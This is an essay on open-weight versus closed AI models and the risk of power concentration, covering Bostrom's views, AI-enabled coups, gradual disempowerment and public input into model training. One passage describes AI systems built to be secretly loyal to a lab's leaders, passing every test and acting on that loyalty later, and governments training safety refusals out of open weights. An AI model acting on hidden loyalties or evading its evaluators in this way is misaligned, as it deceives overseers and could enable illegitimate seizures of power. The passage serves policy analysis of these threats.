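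Some people hope that AI systems will keep one another in check. In the best case Bostrom describes, many systems would pursue different goals and compete for human customers much as companies do now. He thinks this would require a state strong enough to enforce the law on them. Without one, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which allied for safety with whichever great power seemed likely to win. Competing systems can also fail together. In the Flash Crash of 2010, very simple trading programs interacted in unexpected ways and share prices briefly collapsed.

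Musk's argument also has a timing problem. It requires labs to keep publishing until AI is powerful enough for someone to dominate others with it, but Sutskever's plan in 2016 was to become less open as that point approached. Bostrom acknowledges that such a plan could give a lab the early benefits of openness while avoiding the later dangers. But he points out that a lab that can close whenever it likes hasn't credibly committed to sharing anything. For the founders' purpose, this objection is nearly fatal. Early publication may still do a lot of good, but it can't prevent a monopoly from forming later.

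### Small groups and global coordination

Bostrom nevertheless agrees with Musk that if many developers have similar AI, a single developer is less likely to become powerful enough to take all the benefits, and many people's preferences are more likely to influence the future. How much this matters depends partly on how badly one expects a small group in control of AI to behave.

Openness makes a takeover by a small group less likely, but it also makes a singleton less likely, which worries him. A singleton, in his terminology, is a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level, able to solve major problems of global coordination. It might be a dictatorship, but it might also be an institution through which billions of people decide things together, so someone can oppose a takeover by a small group and still want a singleton.

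Bostrom's microorganism example shows why coordination might be necessary, and so does his example of digital minds, AI systems whose welfare matters morally. Each owner would have an incentive to keep adding digital workers until running another cost as much as it could earn by working as hard as possible. If one country passed a law to protect these workers, owners could move the work abroad almost instantly. Only an agreement that covered nearly everyone would hold, and such an agreement is harder to reach when more parties have the technology.

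Bostrom judged that openness about science and code seemed bad on balance for the politics of advanced AI, if the aim is to reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe, though he called his whole analysis tentative. His judgement relies on the hope that a few powerful developers would use their position to arrange good global coordination, which is at least as optimistic as hoping that many developers would restrain one another.

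He also noted that publishing code makes it harder for a government to take over AI development, because it spreads the technology across many organisations and countries. This fits the events of June, when the government could reach every user of Fable 5 with one letter because Anthropic controlled all access to it. Whether that is a danger or a useful safeguard depends on the government and the rules it has to follow. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

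### AI-enabled coups

More recent work looks at how a small group might take power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader would no longer need them. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen, and open weights affect each differently.

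A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Publishing weights does nothing to prevent this and might make it easier. A closed lab can train its model to refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power and can monitor for attempts, but a government with its own copy of the weights can train the refusal out.

The leaders of an AI project could instead build systems that are secretly loyal to them. Such systems would pass every test and act on that loyalty only later, perhaps after an army has adopted them. Outsiders who have the weights can test a model much more thoroughly than customers can. But nobody can yet read a model's loyalties from its weights, so the training data and code matter too. An audit tool like OPEN-1B's would help, although someone would still have to recognise the harmful examples in the data.

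A few senior people could also have exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing such capabilities among several parties who can watch one another. Open publication shares them more widely than any other method, but only after a delay. Several months of exclusive use of an exceptionally capable model might be long enough for a lab's leaders to seize power.

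*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over their governments without a coup. States have listened to their citizens partly because they depend on their citizens' work and taxes, so they would have less reason to listen if AI did most of the work. A citizen with a copy of the best model would have a very useful tool, but her government would still need her less than before. This seems to be the hardest case for Musk's argument, because most people could lose influence even if everyone had AI.

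### The case for openness without equality

Supporters of open models can accept much of this and still prefer publication, because they don't all share Musk's assumption that access makes people equal. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has compared open models with a free press. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and thinks a handful of companies in California or China shouldn't decide what those assistants are like. Small newspapers can matter in a democracy without being as powerful as the government, because they give readers more than one account of events. Similarly, LeCun's argument depends more on there being many different models than on people having equal numbers of copies.

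In 2023, LeCun and others signed a public statement, organised by Mozilla, that rejected the idea that tight proprietary control was the only way to protect society from AI. That argument is strongest against the proposal to leave the best models with a few accountable labs, which is how The Next Web describes Amodei's position. In June, the US government held Anthropic to account with a letter that didn't explain its concern, and the people who depended on the model had no way to appeal. A supporter of closed models could answer that better laws would fix this. Until such laws exist, users who have their own copies are safer from that kind of decision.

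Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in 2025 on the premise that somebody has to keep making open models. The project calls for American labs with 10,000 or more leading chips each. This is a realistic answer to the objection about hardware, because it treats openness as needing continual investment. It also shows how much open models depend on a small number of funders.

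Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, and its government could change its mind about allowing their release. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as capable as Mythos are considered risky, "China will also not want them to be open". If releases stopped, the models people had already downloaded would gradually fall behind the closed ones.

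### Who decides what a lab trains

Bostrom was more enthusiastic about labs publishing their goals, plans and governance arrangements than their code. Outsiders who know what a lab intends to build can object or prepare. A lab can publish its plans without releasing its model weights, or release the weights without publishing its plans.

By the end of June, the US government had more influence over Anthropic's releases than any user did. Anthropic promised it early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. Ordinary users have mostly been able to comment on how chatbots behave. In 2023 Meta, then the best-known publisher of open-weight models, and Stanford University brought together more than 1,500 people from four countries, who discussed principles for chatbots but not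 which models Meta should train.

Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project went further that year. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, and Anthropic trained a small model to follow the result. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. A closed lab therefore gave the public more direct influence over a model's behaviour than most open labs have. But this was an experiment in which Anthropic chose the question and was free to ignore the public's answers.

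Foundations have done more to spread control of AI software than of AI models. In 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation, and no single company now controls it, though the founding board members were all large companies, including Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD. Programmers can improve shared software in small steps on ordinary computers, but a foundation that wanted to govern a leading model would have to raise a very large computing budget and decide how to spend it.

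BigScience, the volunteer project behind BLOOM, came closest to giving outsiders a say in what to train. People could join without working for a particular company. The organisers began with a list of widely spoken languages, and any three or more participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the preparation of the text. BLOOM eventually covered 46 human languages. But participants couldn't decide on their own to train a larger successor, because the French government had paid for the computing time and the grant covered one model.
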